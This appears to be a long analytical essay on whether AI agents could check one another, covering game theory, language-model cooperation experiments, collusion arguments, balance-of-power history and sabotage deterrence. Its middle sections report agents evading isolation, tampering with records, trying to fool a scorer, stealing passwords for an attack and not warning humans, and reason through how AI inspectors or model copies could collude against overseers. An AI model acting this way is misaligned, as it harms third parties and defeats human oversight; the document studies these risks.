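In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) call punishment a second-order dilemma. Everyone benefits when someone punishes a cheat, but the punisher bears the burden, so each agent would prefer to leave the job to another.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and named it the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose n agents see a breach that any one of them can stop. Stopping it is worth v to each agent, and whoever intervenes loses c, which is less than v. They decide at the same time, without consulting one another. Let x be the probability that a given agent does nothing.

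An agent that intervenes gets v − c for certain. If it does nothing, it gets v as long as at least one of the others acts, which happens with probability 1 − x^(n−1). In equilibrium, the two choices are worth the same:

v − c = v × (1 − x^(n−1))

This gives x = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)). The breach goes unpunished if all n agents do nothing, and the chance of that is

x^n = (c/v)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose a watcher loses a fifth as much by intervening as it gains if the breach is stopped, so c/v is 0.2. With two watchers, each intervenes 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither does is 0.04. With ten, each intervenes only about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 0.17. Adding watchers makes it more likely that somebody sees the breach, but less likely that anyone responds once they have all seen it.

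The simplest remedy is to assign the duty to act in advance. If a rota names one watcher for each day and the others would punish it for shirking, nobody has to guess who will act. Brin's rewards would help too. Suppose stopping a breach is worth 100, intervening costs 20, and anyone who intervenes gets 15 back. The net cost falls to 5, and the chance that none of the ten acts drops to under 4 per cent. But if the reward were larger than the cost, agents could profit by accusing innocent peers. The scheme would then need penalties for false accusations and a trial procedure to identify them, and Brin leaves that procedure open.

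One volunteer may not be enough against a powerful offender. In the example with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, all three of the weaker agents have to fight, because if agent 3 doesn't join, the other two have only 9 against the offender's 10. None of them can leave the fighting to the others, but each has to worry that another won't join. Suppose each agent gains 100 from victory, loses 20 by joining the attack, and loses another 80 if it joins and the attack fails. An agent should join only if it is more than about 56 per cent sure that both of the others will. They could reassure each other by talking first, though the offender might overhear them.

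### Experiments with language models

Economists study costly punishment with *public goods games*. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by keeping their own tokens and taking a share of what the others contribute. Human players usually contribute a fair amount at first and less in later rounds. Contributions tend to hold up better when players can pay to punish free riders.

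Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models a version of this game, with seven copies of a model playing 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. Each group multiplied its pot by 1.6. In the first group, an agent could then spend a token to give another member 1 token or take away 3.

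The models punished much less, relative to how often they rewarded, than people did in a similar experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006). People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the nine model settings ranged from 0.00 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.88 for its o3-mini at the highest reasoning setting. Some models cooperated well anyway. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens out of 20 on average, slightly more than people's 18.3, and used only 0.06 punishments per reward.

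This doesn't show that Llama or GPT-4o would tolerate a cheat. No agent in their groups ever contributed little enough to count as a free rider, so there was hardly anyone to punish. Free riding was common among some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time, but it chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, and free riders in the other group could not be punished. People, by contrast, had moved towards the group with sanctions, and about 93 per cent of them were in it by the end. A mutual check that agents can leave freely may therefore lose the members that most need checking, unless the remaining agents refuse to deal with those that leave, as Brin suggests.

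More punishment didn't always help. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards, but it earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment may be part of the reason, since each use destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's.

The second experiment, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5, in groups of four. The agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Teo reports that the option to punish had little effect, and that all but the largest model tended to punish agents that had contributed rather than those that had not. Some human players do this too. If agents checked one another this way, they would punish the members most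 useful to the group.

Teo's results on cooperation suggest a possible reason. In games without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round as they noticed others holding back. The models' contributions rose slightly on average, regardless of model size. When Teo told a model how much the others were contributing, the smaller models barely adjusted, while the largest adjusted about as much as people do. An agent that doesn't respond to what others do cannot direct penalties at the right members, so the smaller models' results may reflect poor play more than unwillingness to enforce rules.

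More capable models might stop cooperating when they know the game is about to end. Teo's models did not, even when they knew they were in the last round. But Teo cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation collapsed in the final round of games with a known end. A purely self-interested agent has no reason to give anything up to punish others in the last round, because it won't benefit from their better behaviour later. If every agent expects this, the threat of punishment isn't credible in the last round and may lose credibility in earlier rounds too. A mutual check, like repeated trade, would therefore work better without a known end date.

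Both experiments come from working papers, and their models are all far weaker than the best systems of 2026, let alone superhuman ones. The penalties were also small and certain to work, whereas a real offender might fight back. Under Brin's proposal, agents could warn each other about a cheat and recognise one they had met before, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prevented this by blocking communication and giving agents new identifiers in every round.

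## When the agents cooperate with one another instead

To check one another and stop an offender, agents have to watch one another, share what they learn, keep promises and act together. A group with those skills can also agree to let an offender carry on, and could use the same skills against people. *Collusion* is cooperation among agents meant to check one another, at the expense of those the check was meant to protect.

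The close watching and quick punishment that would make a mutual check work also help firms fix prices. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 4 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 18 a week until its rival follows. If the rival takes three weeks to notice, the price-cutter gains an extra 24, which four weeks of low prices would wipe out. But if the rival's software notices within an hour, the price-cutter gains only about 0.05. Neither station then has any reason to cut its price, and drivers pay more.

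Language models can arrive at high prices without discussing them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they could not send each other messages, but they could see past prices. They settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The researchers also found signs that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. This matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion, since an agent may just be bad at undercutting. The market was much simpler than a real one, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

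### Why capable agents might side with one another

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligent systems with different goals, sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that the systems cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. To do this, they only need to see that they would all do better by cooperating than by fighting.

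Suppose AI systems A and B each want to control the world's resources for different purposes, and people will switch both off unless they work together. Each values control at 1, and values being switched off or losing to the other at 0. If they join forces against people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being switched off. Cooperating would gain them nothing only if each disliked the other's success as much as it valued its own. A win for the rival would then be worth −1, and the coin toss would be worth 0. Few pairs of goals are so directly opposed, so giving agents different goals doesn't by itself stop them from cooperating.

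This doesn't explain why A would ally with B rather than with people. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, suppose the two AI systems have powers of 5 and 4, and humans have 2. Any two can remove the third, but if nobody can make a binding promise, all three survive, as in the earlier example with powers of 3, 4 and 5.

If the AI systems can make binding promises to each other but humans cannot, the systems remove the humans and agent 4's share rises from 36 to 44 per cent. But if humans can make binding promises too, agent 4 does better by joining them against agent 5, which gives it 67 per cent. A weak ally is attractive because it takes a small share. In this example, humans lose because nobody can make a reliable bargain with them, even though they still have useful power.

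Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to predict one another by reasoning about each other's code, which people cannot do reliably. His argument depends on this difference, because an AI system could then show another that it would keep its word but could not show us.

He applies this to a simple check, in which one AI system designs a machine and another inspects the design for hidden dangers. Suppose the designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector secretly wants paper clips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. The designer wouldn't need to know what the inspector wants, or even send it a message, as long as the inspector can work out that the commitment exists.

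Suppose people reward the inspector with 10 for exposing the design, and the designer's offer of half the universe is worth 50 to it. The inspector should then stay silent if it is more than 20 per cent sure that the designer will keep its promise. Human conspirators have trouble reaching even this level of trust, because whoever gains power first may have no reason to share it. Raising the reward to 40 would raise the required confidence to 80 per cent, but people can't easily offer a reward that competes with half the universe.

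AI systems might also cooperate more easily than people in less exotic ways. They could exchange their internal representations of an idea without putting it into words, and agree on a contract in seconds. Two systems might replace their separate goals with a compromise that gives each roughly what it could have won by fighting. People can't merge their goals this way, although religions and shared ownership of a company sometimes give them a common aim.

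It is uncertain how soon any of this could happen. Current models consist of billions of numbers, and researchers cannot tell from these numbers whether a model will keep a promise. An AI system might be better at reading them, but the system being inspected could show it a doctored copy of its numbers. Systems that cannot verify promises would have to rely on reputation and repeated dealings, as people do.

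### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model may not need promises to cooperate. Suppose two copies have each seen the other break a rule. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so an ordinary self-interested agent reports, which in this case benefits people.

But each copy may expect the other to make the same decision, since both run the same program on nearly the same problem. Let r be the probability that they do. Keeping quiet is then worth 3r and reporting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so keeping quiet is worth more whenever r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This reasoning can therefore favour silence even when the two agents are only fairly similar.

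Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to reason this way. Some think a rational agent should consider only what its decision causes, and one copy's decision doesn't cause the other's. But whether one copy would report another depends on how the model reasons in practice, which its designers may not know.

Even copies that don't reason about each other can fail to catch each other's misconduct. If training has left a model unable to recognise a certain kind of fraud, a second copy will probably miss it too. Copies also share values, so a model whose values permit cheating on a test is unlikely to report a copy that cheats. It is safer to count a thousand copies as one independent check, or at most a few.

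### Drexler's reply

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can easily prevent collusion. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea. He thinks people could have several AI systems propose plans and others criticise them, then choose a plan themselves, without needing to build a single mind that they must either trust or fear. Specialised systems would then carry out the plan in small steps, while others monitored the work and reported to people.

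None of these systems has to be trustworthy by itself. The first two columns below list conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier or harder. The third lists what a mutual check among independent agents would need.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | What a mutual check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Few enough to keep track of one another's strength |
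| Partial cooperation is enough | One defector ruins the scheme | Enough members to overpower an offender |
| Similar agents | Different histories and opposed aims | Similar strength and a shared idea of a breach |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Free communication to share evidence and plan |
| Repeated dealings and visible actions | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Repeated dealings and visible actions |
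| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Little knowledge of the wider situation | Common knowledge of the rules and the members |

Suppose a designer's dangerous plan succeeds only if every critic keeps quiet, and each critic independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. With one critic, the plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With 20 critics it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and with 50 about 0.5 per cent. But if the 50 critics are copies that all speak up or all keep quiet, the plan again succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

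Drexler would also use fixed models that treat each problem as new. A critic that remembers nothing can't return a favour or build a cooperative relationship with a designer. Each system would get only the information its task required, so a critic might not know whose work it was judging or what would happen to that work. Drexler argues that these choices are attractive anyway, because varied critics catch more mistakes and simple connections make software easier to maintain.

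Drexler's argument is a good reply to the claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude, since one workable arrangement is enough to refute it. But the argument concerns systems that answer questions inside a structure people have designed, and it gives much less support to a mutual check among independent agents. As the table shows, such agents would need to talk freely and deal with one another repeatedly, both of which make collusion easier. The lasting identities and shared warnings in Brin's proposal, for instance, would also help systems find reliable partners for a conspiracy.

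Yudkowsky is unconvinced even about the question-answering systems. He objects mainly that the designers are trying to outthink systems much cleverer than themselves. Even if the rewards seem to make betrayal the best choice, the systems may find a way to cooperate that nobody considered. He also thinks it is dangerous to train AI systems to detect one another's lies, because they would have to become good at thinking about minds and deception. He would prefer a single system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all.

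He accepts that developers could probably stop weaker systems from cooperating, but he asks how those systems could protect people from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler would use them to prepare defences in advance, with some systems inventing attacks in simulation and others looking for ways to defeat them. If this worked, later systems could conspire without being able to do much damage. The plan is ambitious because people would have to build the defences as well as design them.

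A reasonable position between the two is that Drexler's precautions might well prevent collusion when a careful developer uses them, and the burden doesn't look prohibitive. Ordinary developers may still skip them, just as many neglect computer security until something goes wrong. Running many copies of the best available model is easier than maintaining 20 different ones, and agents with memory and internet access are more useful than agents without them. On this view, the precautions would give people time to get advice from very capable systems, and they could use that advice to find a more lasting solution.

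Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly because they have different kinds of agents in mind. Yudkowsky is describing agents with goals far beyond their current task, whereas a bribe of half the universe would be worth nothing to a system whose only goal is to answer the current question well. They also disagree about whether designers can control what such systems know and whom they can contact. Yudkowsky's case is much stronger if agents can verify each other's promises but not a person's, while Drexler's is stronger if one honest critic can ruin a conspiracy, provided somebody listens to it.

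### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Agents on the resulting message board then attacked Hugging Face.

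Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining this episode for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board in less than a week, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

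The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that many of them believed were impossible. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They all expected the same scorer, so a trick that got one agent past it might work for the others. The attack grew out of their search for information about the scorer.

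The agents cooperated well. Newcomers usually joined an existing project without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. One agent took over a predecessor's notes and then coordinated hundreds of others, sending about a tenth of all the board's assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding and found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour.

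Some agents even gave up their own chance of success. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and asked them to try risky experiments. One agent agreed, then tried to put off its experiment for two hours. A second agent told the first that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it did.

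Many of the volunteers had little to lose by these sacrifices, because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer in a forbidden way. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", although nobody had told them to. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The investigators did not examine whether this explained the agents' behaviour.

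The agents also developed some of the tools they would need to check one another. They recognised owners of particular jobs, and an agent could ask the others to wait or could veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, and they signed 429 messages. But one agent accepted a signature without checking it, and another gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

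They mostly used this equipment to protect their joint project from mistakes and interference. In the clearest exception, an agent that had gained access to someone's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the board for permission, and another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the idea had the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face passwords used in the attack, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a researcher but not to breaking into a company.

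### Refusals and warnings

Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many knew their task did not permit it. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all after recognising another agent's activity as malicious. They do not say how many agents refused in total. Fewer than a tenth of the 533 failed to join quickly, but some of those may have been busy with other projects. Another agent declined on ethical grounds to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen passwords.

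No agent warned a human. The investigators had an AI model search all the records, and it found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed passwords. Others saw no obvious way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key. They treated the other agents as the proper authority, even though some of those agents were responsible for the problem.

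If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of warning someone, the chance that none did would have been about six in a million. Even if each had a one in 400 chance, the chance that all stayed silent would have been only about 5 per cent. Either the chance was very small for every agent, or the agents were so alike that counting them separately is misleading. The large number of agents didn't hinder collusion here, though Drexler lists large numbers among the conditions that do. The attack didn't need every agent's help, and the agents that stayed out of it didn't warn anyone who could stop it.

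When the agents tried to hide what they were doing, it was almost always from the automated scorer or security software rather than from people. One agent considered keeping a method off the board, partly because wide use might lead someone to fix the weakness. Some agents also gave harmless-looking descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. The agents' cooperation still harmed people, though it fell well short of a conspiracy against humanity.

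Most agents joined mainly to get information, not to help one another. In a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest period, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Twenty-five had received an assignment from another agent. An AI model classified these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

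### What the incident can't settle

All the agents came from one developer, OpenAI. About 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and about 5 per cent were copies of the released GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on similar tasks and expected to gain from the same trick. Agents from rival companies, with different training and opposed interests, might have behaved differently.

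OpenAI had also not asked the agents to watch or report on one another, and nobody offered a reward for informing. The incident therefore shows how similar agents behaved without a mutual check. We can't infer from it how they would have behaved under Brin's scheme, or with Drexler's varied critics and limited channels.

The OpenAI test counts against Drexler's hope that ordinary engineering will produce the right conditions. OpenAI ran many similar agents at once because this was convenient for a large test. It intended to limit communication between them, but the agents got around the limits within a day and could then deal with one another repeatedly for several days. A developer that wanted Drexler's protections would have had to plan for agents actively looking for each other.

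The behaviour appears to be part of a pattern. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents had done so in separate incidents. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* the discovery of another board used by OpenAI agents. He expects agents to invent their own ways of communicating more often as they become more capable, and worries that this could help them develop harmful goals of their own. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

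### A watcher related to the watched

The investigation also ran into the problem of copies, because most of the analysis was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk and colleagues relied on it because the records were far too long for three people to read. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of computing. The analysis produced more than a thousand pages, which were also hard to check.

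The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. One agent had used stolen passwords to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's software, labelling it as routine diagnostics. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that reviewed this episode did not say plainly that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. One of its reasons was that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

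The investigators saw no clear case of the model lying to them, and said better instructions could have prevented some of its errors. Its sympathetic reading may have come from spending so long with one agent's version of events, rather than from a wish to protect that agent. But the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception, and doubted they would have noticed it.

This matters for the figures on refusals and warnings because they depend on the same model's searches, which could have missed both agents that behaved well and agents that behaved badly. An earlier search for deception missed the agents' successful tampering with their own records, and a later search found at least 96 cases of it.

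A model from another developer might have read the records less sympathetically, and comparing its conclusions with GPT-5.6 Sol's would have given the investigators a better test than asking a second copy of Sol. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its agents' private reasoning, and OpenAI limited how many extracts the investigators could publish because it considered even short ones sensitive.

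## How a balance between powerful agents is lost

Agents that never collude can still fail to check one another, because the rough equality between them may not last. States face the same danger. According to *balance-of-power theory*, when one state threatens to dominate, the others resist it, since they want to survive and no higher authority will protect them. They may build up their own forces or form an alliance, both of which political scientists call *balancing*. A state that joins the stronger side instead is *bandwagoning*. It may do this out of fear or, as Randall Schweller stressed in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), for a share of the spoils. Schweller argued against theorists such as Kenneth Waltz, who thought excessive power "elicits the opposition of others" and that balancing is therefore the usual response.

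### How often states contained a leader

Between 431 and 338 BC, the Greek cities combined against Athens, then Sparta, then Thebes, but they failed to stop Macedon. Rome defeated two or arguably three large coalitions on its way to dominance, according to the history blog post *Collections* (2023). Modern Europe fits balance-of-power theory better, since coalitions there contained Louis XIV and defeated Napoleon. Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) refers to a "seemingly ironclad rule" that dominant states provoke the other great powers and lose to them.

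The rule looks weaker outside Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) describe eight cases in which balancing failed, including those of Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin, which conquered all its rivals. They were looking for counterexamples to a universal law, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often balancing fails. But the cases do suggest that a single power is likely to dominate if it can absorb and administer what it conquers, and if no new powers arrive from outside. Conquered provinces need governors and often rebel. An AI agent that seized a data centre might be running copies of itself there the same day, so it would absorb its conquests far more easily than Rome did.

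Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) studied five centuries of alliances and found that states often balanced against the leading power within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the world as a whole. When power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mostly wanted access to markets, not other great powers' land. Chan's *Looking for Balance* similarly argues that a leader's conduct matters more than its strength, and contrasts Bismarck's Germany, which calmed its neighbours, with Napoleon's France.

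This is discouraging for a mutual check among AI agents, because an agent that became powerful by selling useful services would look more like a sea power than like Napoleon. Its peers might prefer to trade with it until they could no longer stop it. States have also been slow to combine, and the political scientists Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato reported in 2015 that there had been almost no firm balancing coalitions in peacetime in the previous 200 years. An AI agent's rivals might not have years to lose battles and try again, as Napoleon's enemies did.

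### Unequal growth

A small difference in growth rates can end a balance quickly. Suppose four agents start with equal power. One doubles its power every 4 months and the other three double theirs every 6. After t months, the leader matches the other three together when

2^(t/4) = 3 × 2^(t/6)

which gives t = 12 × log₂3, or about 19 months.

| Month | Leader | Each of the others | The other three together |
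|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 19 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| 24 | 64 | 16 | 48 |

The others have less time than this suggests, because after 12 months the leader is as strong as any two of them. From then on, all three have to fight, and if one stays out or joins the leader, the other two can't win. Tripling the number of slower agents to nine only doubles the time the leader needs to outweigh them, to 38 months.

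Shared technology would slow or stop the leader's rise. If the other three could copy each of its advances after a fixed delay, they would grow as fast as it did, only later. In this example, the leader would never outweigh them combined as long as the delay was less than about 6.3 months. A limit on hardware would also help. If no agent could exceed 16 times its starting power, the leader would reach the limit in month 16, when the other three would together have 19 times one agent's starting power. They would each reach the limit eight months later. Somebody would have to enforce the limit, perhaps through the renewable chip licences described earlier, and the limit would fail once the leader could make its own chips.

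AI that improves AI would have the opposite effect. If the leader's doubling time fell from 4 months to 1, a seven-week delay in copying the leader would be enough for it to outweigh the other three combined. Even a head start could become decisive by itself. Suppose all four agents improve themselves, so that an agent with twice the power grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and one agent starts 10 per cent ahead. By the time the others have grown about sevenfold, the leader has grown twentyfold and outweighs them combined. Under ordinary exponential growth at a common rate, its lead would have stayed at 10 per cent.

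Researchers disagree about whether one country could gain a decisive lead in AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt it, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research might leap to superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. The growth examples show that they could both be right, because a gap of a few months that is harmless when progress is slow can be decisive when it is fast. The closeness of rivals today is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if progress accelerated.

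To survive unequal growth, the group would need to limit an agent's share of power before that share became dangerous. In the example with four agents, the leader's share passes one third after about 7 months and one half after about 19. A rule that no agent may hold more than a third of the total would therefore leave about a year to enforce it before the leader held half. The rule would also apply to an agent that had done nothing except grow, which is a problem if it grew by being useful. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on AI from the Californian non-profit Foresight Institute, argues that any agent has an interest in upholding a shared framework if it is "a small player" among many others. That seems right, and it implies that the leader's interest in the framework shrinks as the leader grows.

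### Striking first

Agents that see a rival pulling ahead may attack before it becomes too strong to beat. Suppose agents A and B are evenly matched and each control half of the world's resources. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, as in Salib and Goldstein's example, A can expect only 40 per cent from attacking, less than the 50 per cent it already has, so it stays at peace. But if A thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B is about to become unbeatable and take everything, A's expected share from waiting falls below 40 per cent, and it does better by attacking now.

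The Foresight chapter points out that a power that believes a rival is about to take over the world has reason to destroy it, even if the technology it fears is impossible. It concludes that a plausible plan to build a single dominant AI is dangerous long before anyone completes it. The agent that is catching up, B, is also dangerous to the one ahead, A, because B can work out that A is tempted to attack and may decide to attack first.

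Everyone would be calmer if they doubted that a lead was worth much. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of a race to build human-level AI could dominate the losers. If A came to agree with them, its estimate might fall below 20 per cent. But they also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of such a race, since a country that believes the lead is decisive may attack. They think this is especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

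Surprise can start a war even when no agent's power is growing. If attacking without warning raised the attacker's chance of victory from 50 to 70 per cent, an attack would be worth 56, compared with 50 for peace. An attack is worth more than peace whenever surprise raises the chance of victory above 62.5 per cent. Nuclear powers reduced this temptation by putting missiles in submarines, where a first strike is unlikely to destroy them. AI agents could similarly keep copies of themselves in many places. This would make them harder to punish but also safer from one another, because none could hope to win with a single strike. A mutual check needs agents that no single rival can destroy but that the rest together can stop. There may be a wide range of conditions in which both are true, but nobody has shown that there is.

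### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn the temptation to strike first into a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose that states deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that looks likely to produce one. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think MAIM is already the default, because it is relatively easy to spy on a rival's AI project and damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

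The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes. The state acting therefore needn't survive a first strike, and its sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, talk regularly about which activities would provoke them, and let one another verify activity in their data centres.

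Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues object that such threats may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and one project in ten escapes sabotage. If sabotage carries no further penalty, trying is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth 0. A penalty of just over 11 for getting caught would make giving up the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but reply that rising penalties and the expense of protecting the project would slow them down. This is a fair answer to the arithmetic, but further penalties could also turn a dispute over a data centre into a war.

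If the threat of sabotage doesn't deter rivals, the sabotage itself has to work every time. A saboteur who succeeds nine times in ten has only a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten attempts in a row. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions whether repeated sabotage is viable and whether leaders would go through with it. It also notes that projects must be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, while leaving rival governments able to watch and damage them.

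Other critics think events would move too fast or be too hard to see. David Abecassis suggests that fully automated AI research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could choose an earlier tripwire if necessary. Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden advances that outsiders can't see. According to the LessWrong post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, MAIM has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing only its own), and its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

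They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that discussing it beforehand is better than not. They are less convincing when they defend vague limits by pointing out that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons. A nationwide blackout is hard to miss, but a company can automate its research one task at a time, and its rivals may disagree for months about whether it has crossed a limit.

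MAIM is a proposal about governments, but AI agents could threaten to halt one another's upgrades in the same way. They could probably detect and respond to an upgrade faster than people could. The threat would keep a balance among them only if each agent upgraded where the others could see it, and if the others could halt the upgrade by means well short of destroying the agent.

### Why bargaining fails

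War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that rational opponents ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard analysis in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Let p be A's chance of winning everything, and let a and b be the losses that war would inflict on A and B. Fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

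p − a and p + b

With p at 0.6 and losses of 0.1 each, any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent is better than war for both. Such a range always exists as long as war causes losses. Fearon identified three reasons why opponents might still fail to agree.

One is *private information*, which gives each side a reason to bluff. Suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A would win a war half the time, and a 30 per cent chance that A has a secret weapon and would win 80 per cent of the time. War again costs each side 10 per cent of the total. A weak A will accept 40 per cent, but a strong one will insist on 70. If B offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak and has to fight when A is strong, so it gets 45 on average. B therefore does better by making the low offer, although this leads to war 30 per cent of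 the time. A strong A can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak A would say the same.

AI agents might be able to judge each other's strength by inspecting one another. People can't prove to an enemy that they have revealed everything in their minds and arsenals, whereas two AI agents might at least show each other their code. However, disclosing an advantage can destroy it. If A's secret weapon is a flaw in B's software, B will repair the flaw once A reveals it. To avoid this, the agents could together build a program that examines both of them and reports only who would probably win. Cryptographers can already prove that they know a secret without revealing it, though proving one's strength in a war is a much vaguer task. An agent might also hide forces where the inspection doesn't reach, and the only way to find out what a very complicated program will do may be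 to run it.

A *commitment problem*, such as the temptation to strike first, arises when the sides can find a deal but can't trust each other to keep it. B could offer to leave A with 45 per cent forever, which A would prefer to the 40 it expects from fighting. But once B is unbeatable, nothing forces it to keep its word. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American assurances about how the United States would use a superintelligence would do little to reassure Russia.

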